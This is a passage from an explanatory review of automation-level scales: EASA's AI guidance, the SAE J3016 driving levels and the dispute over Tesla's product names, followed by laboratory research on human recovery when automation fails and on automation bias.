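EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance for Level 3 and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). EASA still described it as a proposed issue in September 2026.

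EASA is developing the binding rules separately. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The comment period for the first ended in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

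### What a single ladder leaves out

Combining the columns loses information, as the conflict-detection tools show. One waits for a request and the other interrupts with alerts, and this difference determined which of them suited complex airspace. Both are at Level 0 on the Master Plan's ladder because they only analyse information, and both would be at Level 1A on EASA's scale if they used machine learning. A planner who looked only at the level would have no reason to expect controllers to do better with one than with the other.

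The label "low automation" for Level 0 has a similar problem. Many of the ground functions that Save and colleagues rated were at A5 or B5, the highest levels in those columns. A control centre can therefore have fully automatic analysis of its traffic and still be at Level 0.

The Master Plan has no level for some combinations of automated and human work. When a pilot flies a TCAS manoeuvre by hand, the system makes the decision and the pilot carries it out. The Master Plan covers air traffic management rather than cockpit equipment, but its levels could not describe the same arrangement in a control room, because at every level where the automation chooses a solution, it also implements it. The more directive arrival manager therefore has no level, since it worked out one precise solution that the controller then had to pass on to the pilot.

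EASA classifies a mixed system by the highest level that any part of it reaches, and tells developers to assume the higher level if they are in doubt. This is sensible for a regulator because it prevents a demanding function from being overlooked among simple ones, but two systems at Level 2B may then have little else in common. The treatment of actions is less clear. EASA notes that a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically without affecting its classification. Elsewhere in the same concept paper, it has the user carry out all actions at Level 1 and places automatic execution of a person's decision at Level 2A.

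The ladders include some details that the LOAT lacks. Level 4 of the Master Plan specifies the conditions in which a system can work and who must take over when it leaves them, and the LOAT has no entry for either. EASA's distinction between full, partial and limited authority also makes it clearer who has the final say. A designer could add these details to a matrix and keep its columns. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a more recent proposal, keeps a separate level for each stage and has designers break a task into its parts before assigning levels.

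A fixed level is a particular problem for systems that change how much they do during a shift. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues (2026) describe growing interest in such adaptive automation for air traffic control, where it could respond to changes in demand while keeping controllers engaged and in charge. The system might only provide information in a quiet period and take over some actions in a busy one. EASA acknowledges that levels of automation can change during operations, but a system's AI level stays the same and reflects the most the system can do.

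## The SAE scale for road vehicles, Level 0 to Level 5

Unlike EASA's fixed AI levels, the SAE levels describe the driving feature in use at a given moment, so a car can change levels several times during a trip. A driver might leave home with every feature off (Level 0), let the car steer and control its speed on a motorway (Level 2), and get out at a shopping centre while the car finds a parking space by itself (Level 4).

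Standard J3016 defines these levels. Its current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September. It keeps the six level numbers of earlier editions but replaces short names such as "partial" and "conditional" with longer descriptions. The detailed definitions below come from the edition SAE International (2021) published under the same title.

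The levels differ in whether the system steers, controls the speed or does both; who watches the road and responds to it; who takes over when the system can no longer drive; and whether the system works only in certain conditions.

### Who steers and controls the speed

These questions concern the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals so that others notice the car. It does not include deciding where and when to travel. A feature that keeps the car in the middle of its lane automates part of the task, but a navigation system that plans the route does not.

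At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both at once. For example, a Level 1 parking feature turns the wheel while the driver works the pedals, and a Level 2 parking feature does both while the driver supervises.

The system has to do its part on a sustained basis, meaning it keeps responding to its surroundings, such as lane markings and other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control qualifies for Level 1 because it adjusts the car's speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Conventional cruise control holds a set speed regardless of traffic, so a car with only that feature switched on is still at Level 0.

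### Who watches the road

A Level 2 feature has to detect some things, such as lane lines and the car ahead, to steer and keep its distance. It cannot recognise or respond to everything, so the driver has to deal with the rest. The driver must also supervise the feature and correct it when necessary, for instance by braking if it gets too close to another car in a bend.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained this duty in an interview for SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driver using a Level 2 feature must be ready to take over at any time, with or without notice, because another car may cut in or something may fall off a truck ahead. She placed General Motors' Super Cruise at Level 2 even though drivers can use it hands-free, because the position of the driver's hands does not affect the level. Super Cruise does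 not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task while it is on, and the person no longer has to watch the road. J3016 reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels and calls Level 1 and 2 features "driver support". Wendling said the committee wanted "a very bright line" between the two groups. A feature that the driver must watch for mistakes is at Level 2 or below, so a carmaker cannot claim that it does all the driving.

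### Who takes over

A system that drives well in normal conditions may not be able to cope with its own faults. J3016 therefore treats the fallback, the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, as a separate function. Either a person continues driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or stop in its lane if it can go no further.

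At Level 3, the person is responsible for the fallback. The car issues a takeover request, which SAE calls a request to intervene, and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. For example, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams may reach a crash and be unable to find a way past. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel and drives around the crash.

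The person also has to respond to an evident malfunction even if no alert sounds. SAE International expects them to notice a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, for example, but not the glass falling out of a side mirror. The standard calls this readiness to respond "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since people can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. Critics of Level 3 doubt that people will respond quickly and well enough.

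Wendling added that a Level 3 car has to handle every urgent situation itself, because it makes no sense to hand over the driving when a crash is moments away. Some Level 3 cars may also be able to pull over by themselves when there is a free shoulder. They remain at Level 3 if they cannot do this every time, for example if a fault could occur on a bridge with no shoulder. If the person ignores a takeover request, the car may stop in its lane, but under J3016 this is an extra precaution that does not affect the car's level.

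At Level 4 the system performs the fallback whenever one is needed. A person who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a Level 4 feature drives on the motorway is still only a passenger. The car may prompt this person to resume driving before the exit, but if they don't respond, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) used Waymo's cars as the current example of this level.

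People outside the car can also affect its level. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If an employee at an operations centre steers it around the car with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling put the vehicle at Level 3. If the employee sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is at Level 4, though a passenger might not notice the difference.

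### Where the system can drive

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day or a particular area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Features at Levels 1 to 4 have a limited design domain, while the domain at Level 5 is unlimited.

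A Level 5 car could drive wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in its region of the world. It would not have to drive through a white-out snowstorm or along a flooded road, and could pull over and wait as a person would. A car restricted to the United States for legal or business reasons could still be Level 5, because those reasons do not limit its driving ability. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) observed that because of such qualifications, even experts can disagree about the border between Levels 4 and 5.

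The answers to the four questions produce this table, which follows the 2021 edition.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, after an alert or evident malfunction | Limited |
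| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each level from 1 to 4 gives the system one more part of the driving task. Level 5 only removes the limits on where the system can drive.

### New descriptions for the same numbers

The 2026 edition explains more about what people have to do at each level. The right-hand column below condenses its wording.

| Level | Name in 2021 | Description in 2026 |
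|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No driving automation |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Support for steering or speed; driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Support for steering and speed; driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automated driving in defined conditions; a person must drive after an alert or evident malfunction |
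| 4 | High driving automation | Automated driving in defined conditions; nobody needs to drive to reduce risk |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive; nobody needs to drive |

SAE International changed the wording to make the differences between levels easier to understand, and warned that the new descriptions are still not the definitions. They seem clearly better, because "partial", "high" and "full" sound like amounts of automation, and a driver could not tell from "partial" or "conditional" who was supposed to watch the road. The new wording for Level 2 includes the duty to watch the road. The change also removes the name that SAE's Level 3 shared with Level 3 of the European ATM Master Plan.

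However, the new descriptions mention defined conditions only at Levels 3 and 4, even though the 2021 edition also gave Levels 1 and 2 limited design domains. Someone who read only the short description of Level 2 might think such a feature works on any road.

### How the scale developed

Two government bodies had scales before SAE did. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) created one for a study of the legal consequences of automation. The study appeared in English in 2013. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued another scale that year, with Levels 0 to 4. Its top level covered any vehicle that could drive an entire trip by itself, so it combined what became SAE's Levels 4 and 5.

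SAE's committee largely adopted the German levels. According to SAE International, it added a sixth level for driving without a limited design domain, changed the names to fit, and defined terms such as the dynamic driving task and the minimal risk condition. The result was SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014). This first edition concentrated on the three highest levels and described the lower ones only as points of reference. It used the term "driving mode" for what later became the operational design domain.

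The US government soon dropped its own scale. Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart* reported that the Department of Transportation used SAE's six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles. SAE revised J3016 in 2016 and 2018, and in 2021 published a joint edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote driving and remote assistance. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, described a gradual shift from technical vocabulary towards the roles of the people involved.

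### Four common misreadings

An SAE level describes the driving feature in use, so the common shorthand "Level 2 car" can mislead. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. When all of them are off, it is at Level 0. A crash report that gives only the highest level a car can reach omits the important fact of which features were on at the time.

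A level also records the role that the designers gave the person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the job of driving. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person who must take over, so the car does not become Level 4. Similarly, a prototype feature that engineers intend for Level 4 is at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to watch it.

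For this reason, according to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a car's level, and manufacturers assign levels from what they know of their own designs. A car could drive for months without help and still be at Level 2, because its manufacturer does not promise that it will manage the next situation. Likewise, a Level 5 feature would not drop to Level 4 just because it could not drive on one road.

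Another misreading is to count every automatic function in a car toward its level. Automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and blind spot warnings are outside the scale because they only warn the driver or intervene for a moment, and the driver's job stays the same. A car can have all of them and still be at Level 0. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, while J3016 excludes it as a momentary intervention. Kim and colleagues seem to have meant a feature that steers continuously to keep the car centred, which would be at Level 1, so the disagreement may only be about the name.

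A higher level is not necessarily safer. J3016 describes its levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers label different arrangements and do not rank them by merit or technical difficulty. Airport shuttles that run on a closed course behind barriers have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The 2026 edition includes a note that J3016 is not a safety standard, so comparing how often cars crash at different levels requires crash data.

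### Tesla's supervised feature and its name

A product's name can be a poor guide to its level, as Tesla's driver assistance shows. Wendling classified Tesla's Autopilot as Level 2 in her 2021 interview. The more capable feature now sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2, however many manoeuvres it can perform, because a driver must supervise it.

In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the case concerned marketing from May 2021 onward, mainly on Tesla's website. The website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV objected that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles,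 either then or at the time of its decision.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that both names were misleading and broke state law. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge wrote that Tesla followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

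The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before suspending the dealer licence. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it also stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing and avoided the suspension.

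Tesla then went to court to reverse the decision and regain the right to use both names. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quoted its argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the features did not make the car autonomous. Car owners have separately asked a federal appeals court to let them bring claims about Tesla's self-driving advertising as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

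J3016 can determine the feature's level but cannot resolve the legal dispute. Under the 2021 edition, a system's design and the instructions to its user determine the user's role. Tesla instructed drivers to supervise, which makes the feature Level 2, and its lawyers could point to those instructions. But its advertisement described a trip on which the person has nothing to do, which sounds more like Level 4. A correct level in a technical document would not have kept a buyer who believed the advertisement from misunderstanding the driver's role.

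Some evidence suggests that names matter beyond this one company. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues in which drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". The same study reported that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was on the European market at the time. That figure shows widespread confusion, but not how much of it came from product names, news coverage or wishful thinking.

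### Two cars on the LOAT

The table uses the LOAT's four columns to compare a Level 2 motorway feature with a Level 4 one, both in cars with a steering wheel and pedals. The ratings are the author's own, not SAE's or the SESAR team's.

| LOAT column | Level 2 motorway feature | Level 4 motorway feature |
|---|---|---|
| A: Information acquisition | A5: designers decide what the software filters out, and the driver cannot see the criteria | A5: the same |
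| B: Information analysis | B5: software analyses the traffic with parameters that designers set | B5: the same |
| C: Decision and action selection | C6: software makes most steering and speed decisions without announcing them | C6: the same |
| D: Action implementation | D5: system starts each correction; driver can adjust or stop it | D6: system starts each action; person can stop it, perhaps after a delay |

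Several of these ratings are debatable. The driver of a Level 2 car can often choose the following distance, which would support B4. The rating in column D depends on what counts as starting an action. The driver switches the feature on, but the system then starts each steering and braking action, so D5 fits better than D3. A Level 4 taxi that gives its passengers no way to steer might be rated D7.

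The two profiles are almost the same, even though one driver has to watch the road constantly and the other may sleep. The LOAT records what a person can do while the system acts, such as adjust or stop it. SAE sorts features by what the person must do, and the LOAT has no column for that.

Rating every driving function on the LOAT could show the difference. When a Level 2 system cannot recognise something, such as unusual debris, the driver has to spot it, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. That function would be rated A0, B0, C0 and D0. A study of automation could easily omit it because no machine performs it, but it is the reason the driver has to stay alert.

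The columns also distinguish between features that SAE puts at the same level. One Level 2 feature might suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to agree, which is C2. Another Level 2 feature might decide to change lanes and inform the driver, which is C4. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) notes that international rules now permit the second kind. The driver's experience of the two is quite different, and so are the mistakes they might lead to.

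### Criticisms and the committee's replies

A common criticism, reviewed by Kim and colleagues, is that the scale makes automation seem to grow in a straight line, with machines steadily replacing people and more automation always better. The committee calls the levels nominal, but this is only a partial defence, because SAE International also says that one of its changes to the German scale was to describe a "step-wise progression through the levels". The system's share of the work does grow from Level 0 to Level 4. Safety and usefulness do not necessarily grow with it, but numbering the levels from 0 to 5 encourages readers to assume that they do, even if the committee calls the levels nominal.

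Another criticism is that a single number combines the person's role with the places where a system works. A shuttle on a fixed campus route and a taxi that covers a large city can both be at Level 4. The standard acknowledges that role and design domain are independent and explains that it merged them for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore has to include both its level and its design domain, but advertisements and news reports usually give only the level.

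Carmakers have responded by inventing levels in between. S&P Global uses "Level 2+" for systems that allow hands-free driving and mentions "L2++" as another name for the advanced ones. In China, "L2.9" became a marketing slogan, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. J3016 rules out fractions, and Wendling insisted, "There are no in-betweens!" She is right about the driver's duty, since a person using an "L2.9" system has to watch the road as much as one using a basic Level 2 system. But the slogans also reflect real differences within Level 2, which covers everything from a simple motorway aid to a system that changes lanes by itself, and buyers want to know which one they are paying for.

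The scale also captures little of how people and machines work together. In haptic shared control, for example, the driver and the system both apply force to the steering wheel, and each can sense what the other is doing. SAE's levels can't describe this well because they assign each part of the driving task to either the driver or the system. Some researchers have proposed adapting Sheridan's ten levels for cars instead, but Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study found those levels also confusing to interpret and apply.

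Wendling's general defence was that J3016 is a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and that without it people would lack the vocabulary to argue about it. She also said that it was an engineering standard and not really aimed at the public. That is harder to accept, because the 2021 edition lists usefulness in law, media and public discourse among its guiding principles, and SAE has issued a public chart of the levels since 2016. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) presented a new version of the chart as a way to make the standard clearer to consumers.

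The European car safety programme Euro NCAP and BASt, whose earlier levels SAE had borrowed, both use a simpler scheme for the public. It has three modes instead of six numbered levels, and each mode is defined by what the person has to do. In assisted driving (roughly Levels 1 and 2), the driver remains fully responsible. In automated driving (roughly Level 3), the person must resume driving when alerted. In autonomous driving (roughly Levels 4 and 5), the person never has to drive.

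In 2023 Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed classifying systems by what the driver's eyes and hands must do, as eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off or no driver. This gives hands-free Level 2 systems their own category, which J3016 does not, and most people would understand it at once. But "eyes-off" does not specify whether people may fall asleep or must stay ready for a takeover request, which is the difference between Levels 3 and 4. Mobileye itself also continued to use the older vocabulary. Kim and colleagues reproduce a 2024 page from its website that promotes an "L2+" system.

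Kim and colleagues propose separating what the system can do, and where, from what the person is responsible for. Experts would have detailed categories for each, and the public would see a few modes such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. This would answer the criticism about design domains, but the evidence for the proposal is thin. It comes mainly from one workshop with seven experts based in Europe, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether drivers understand the new terms better. Drivers might find "assisted driving" and "supervised automation" hard to tell apart, since they have to supervise in both.

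SAE's committee had similar trouble with its chart. Wendling said that its members and professional designers had worked hard on a graphic version of the levels but could not find a correct way to draw the task that separates Level 2 from Level 3, which is watching the road and responding to it.

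## Laboratory experiments on what happens when automation fails

The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice when the system makes a mistake, and the person in a Level 3 car has to take over after an alert. Both duties depend on people being able to return to a task that a machine has been doing, and Bainbridge doubted that they could. Psychologists have since tested her argument by giving people an automated task, making the automation fail and measuring how well those people carry on by hand. Psychologists call this return-to-manual performance.

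### A navigation aid that stopped working

Early experiments mostly compared people who had automation with people who had none. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) also varied how much the automation did. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a choice. In one condition they decided without help, and in another the system decided alone. In the three intermediate conditions, the system recommended a choice, acted once the student approved, or acted unless the student vetoed it. The expert system then failed, and the students had to decide for themselves.

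Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route compares the alternatives and remembers something about them, but someone watching a computer choose can follow along without doing either. Endsley and Kiris therefore favoured intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person involved in the decision.

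The delay they found in people's decisions does not necessarily mean the decisions were wrong. In slides for a talk in 2000, Endsley divided the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. A person can be good at one and bad at the other, and some later experiments measured them separately.

### Ten levels and a screen of moving boxes

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a larger experiment with ten levels of automation, which are different from the ten levels of 1978. Each level divides four functions between the person and the computer: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The table omits monitoring, which the person and the computer share at every level except the first and last.

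| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2: Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3: Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4: Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5: Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6: Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7: Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
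| 8: Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9: Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10: Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned a reward for eliminating a box before it arrived and received a penalty if they were too late. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation stopped three times at random moments, and the student worked by hand for a minute. In the other two the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions to test the student's situation awareness.

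While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse at levels where both they and the computer generated options. Kaber and Endsley suspected that this extra planning overloaded the students.

After a failure, students who had been lining up boxes for the computer to process, as at Levels 3 and 8, took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes than students who had been selecting boxes one at a time. Kaber and Endsley thought the first group were concentrating on boxes further ahead and so missed what was happening at the time, including the failure. Level 3 was among the worst levels after a failure, although it had been among the best while the automation worked. Endsley and Kaber's full study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*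 (1999), also found that automating implementation helped people most in normal running but made their recovery from failures worse.

These results complicate the explanation from 1995. Students understood the situation better at Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select the option themselves, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen. Yet Level 8 was one of the two levels with the worst recovery, so good awareness before a failure did not guarantee a good response to it. Levels 3 and 8 are both intermediate, so the advice to keep the person at a middle level is too simple, because it matters which part of the task the person keeps.

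Kaber and Endsley nevertheless recommended intermediate levels and expected them to improve safety in refineries and nuclear plants. Their evidence came from students eliminating coloured boxes, so the safety benefit was only a reasonable hypothesis.

### How the 2014 meta-analysis worked

Experiments like these were small and had conflicting results. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 18 experiments, to test the lumberjack effect. In this effect, more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall.

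To compare such different experiments, they ranked the conditions within each one by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. None of the 18 experiments compared a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a later one, so every system had a clear rank.

Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the same conditions by how well people had performed. Two conditions received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant in the original experiment. The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported how large their effects were.

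The last step was to calculate Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when they agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an experiment compares three medical aids. The first diagnoses the patient's problem, the second also recommends a treatment, and the third also gives the treatment. Their degrees of automation are 1, 2 and 3. Each aid then fails, and doctors have to continue without it. The best performance after a failure gets the highest rank.

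| What happens after the failure | Performance ranks for degrees 1, 2 and 3 | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is worse at each higher degree | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Performance is worse only at degree 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | −.82 |
| Degree 2 is best and degree 3 is worst | 2, 3, 1 | −.33 |

The three conditions form three pairs. In the first row, the more automated aid has the worse result in every pair, so tau is (0 − 3) / 3 = −1. In the last row, the result for degree 2 is better than for degree 1, but the result for degree 3 is worse than for both, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −.33. In the middle row, the more automated aid has the worse result in two pairs and the third pair is tied. With the usual correction for ties, tau is −2 / √(3 × 2) = −.82, where 3 is the number of pairs and 2 is the number without a tie.

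Tau measures how consistently performance falls as automation increases, but not by how much. If doctors using the more automated of two aids take a second longer to recover when it fails, and the difference is statistically significant, the comparison counts as much as if they had taken ten minutes longer.

### The overall results

Onnasch and colleagues calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the values. The experiments did not all measure the same things, so the averages are based on different numbers of experiments.

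| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | Worse |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | Lower, but not significantly |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Worse |

All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit in normal running is the most consistent result, since 12 of the 16 experiments found it and only one found the opposite. The drop in performance after a failure is less consistent. With more automation, return-to-manual performance fell in five of the nine experiments, changed little or not at all in three, and improved in one.

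Onnasch and colleagues considered the effect fairly conclusively confirmed, which seems too strong for the declines in return-to-manual performance (p = .03) and situation awareness (p = .049). Both results came from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction and therefore reach significance more easily. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the conventional limit of .05.

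Their measure of awareness combined direct tests, such as questions asked while the simulation was paused, with errors that people made when the automation went wrong, such as following bad advice. If such an error counts as lost awareness, lost awareness cannot independently explain it.

The meta-analysis also lists Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment as one in which workload rose strongly with automation (+.80), whereas the experiment's abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the options. The two statements may refer to different comparisons, but the discrepancy is another reason to put little weight on the workload average.

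Endsley and Kiris's experiment has a tau of −.84 for both awareness and return-to-manual performance. With five conditions, that value means students were no better prepared after working at any level of automation than after working by hand. Intermediate levels may still prepare people better than full automation does.

### Two experiments behind the −.90

The most influential claim in the meta-analysis is that return-to-manual performance begins to suffer when automation moves from information analysis, where the system helps a person understand the situation, to action selection, where it also helps choose what to do. Onnasch and colleagues suspected a boundary here and picked out six experiments that compared systems on both sides of it. In these experiments, the average for routine performance rose to +.68, and the average for return-to-manual performance fell to −.90.

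The second number suggests that people become much worse at recovering once a machine chooses for them. Onnasch and colleagues attributed this to people no longer choosing actions themselves, since choosing an action helps a person remember the situation. But the table of results has values for return-to-manual performance for only two of the six experiments, −1 and −.82, which average about −.91. Manzey, Onnasch and their colleague Juliane Reichenbach ran both in Berlin, so the −.90 comes from two experiments by one research group. The other seven experiments on return-to-manual performance average only about −.17.

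Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, described the experiment with the value of −.82. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Faults such as a blocked or leaking valve could disturb the oxygen supply or the cabin pressure. The students had to find the cause and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. They also had to record the carbon dioxide reading once a minute.

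Some students did all this unaided, and the others had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the necessary actions, which the student carried out. The third carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload while they were reliable, and the size of the benefit depended on the degree of automation. Students who had used the third aid had difficulty when they had to return to manual work.

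This result suggests that worse recovery starts at a higher level of automation than the meta-analysis concluded. The second aid was already past the meta-analysis's boundary because it told students what to do, but they still had to do it themselves. A tau of −.82 is also the value for three aids when only the most automated one leads to worse recovery, as in the second row of the example above. The experiment therefore suggests that recovery gets worse when people stop carrying out the actions, which matches what Endsley and Kaber found with the moving boxes. The other Berlin experiment, with a value of −1, may support the earlier boundary, but one experiment is little to base a general rule on.

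*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a flight experiment, also suggests a benefit from keeping the last step manual. In one condition the computer found a target, identified it and released the weapon. In another, the pilot released the weapon and the computer did the rest. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster on a separate monitoring task, which was always manual. This difference appeared without the targeting aid failing, so the result concerns attention during normal operation rather than recovery from a failure.

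### Breakdowns and wrong advice

A user can see when a navigation aid has stopped working, but wrong advice from the aid may look the same as good advice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow such advice without weighing the evidence.

Manzey and colleagues described an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) that tested pilots with two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either aid when it was right but worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the information did not fit. Errors by the aid hurt performance more when it also recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions, where wrong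 advice did the most damage when the aid gave one specific recommendation.

These results support the boundary between analysis and action selection, but for a different kind of failure. Participants did not have to take over a task after a breakdown, so the results are not included in the −.90. In the Berlin space capsule experiment, however, automation bias appeared with aids at all three degrees of automation. Even an aid that only diagnosed the fault could lead students to accept a wrong diagnosis.

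How carefully people check an aid's diagnosis may matter more than the degree of automation. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, usually without checking every reading that would have shown it was wrong. People who had seen the aid fail during training relied on it less. Some people who looked at the contradictory readings still followed the advice. Manzey and colleagues concluded from a second experiment that people might discount such readings or look at them without taking them in. Drivers can likewise look at the road while paying little attention to it.

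One experiment found that people recovered better with more automation. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Participants with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better after it failed completely. The result is hard to interpret because the veto had a fixed time limit and practice also had a strong effect. But it shows that more automation need not make people passive if the design gives them a reason to check.

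### Who took part

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the pattern, but with only three expert experiments they could easily have missed a difference. Studies in nuclear control-room simulators later led to a dispute about whether the lumberjack effect applies to such complex work.

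Inexperienced participants could bias the result in either direction. Students lack a professional's long-practised manual skills, so they may find a failure harder to deal with. But an experiment that lasts an hour or two leaves no time for skills to fade, and participants may expect something to go wrong. A controller or driver who has relied on a system for years could be worse prepared. None of the experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants by showing them a failure beforehand, although this is one of the more obvious remedies.

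### Tests since the meta-analysis

Most later experiments have found some drawback to more automation, but not always the same one. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants tracked and classified vessels around a submarine. One group worked without automation, a second received recommended classifications, and a third used a system that classified the vessels itself. Late in the task, the automation began to misclassify vessels.

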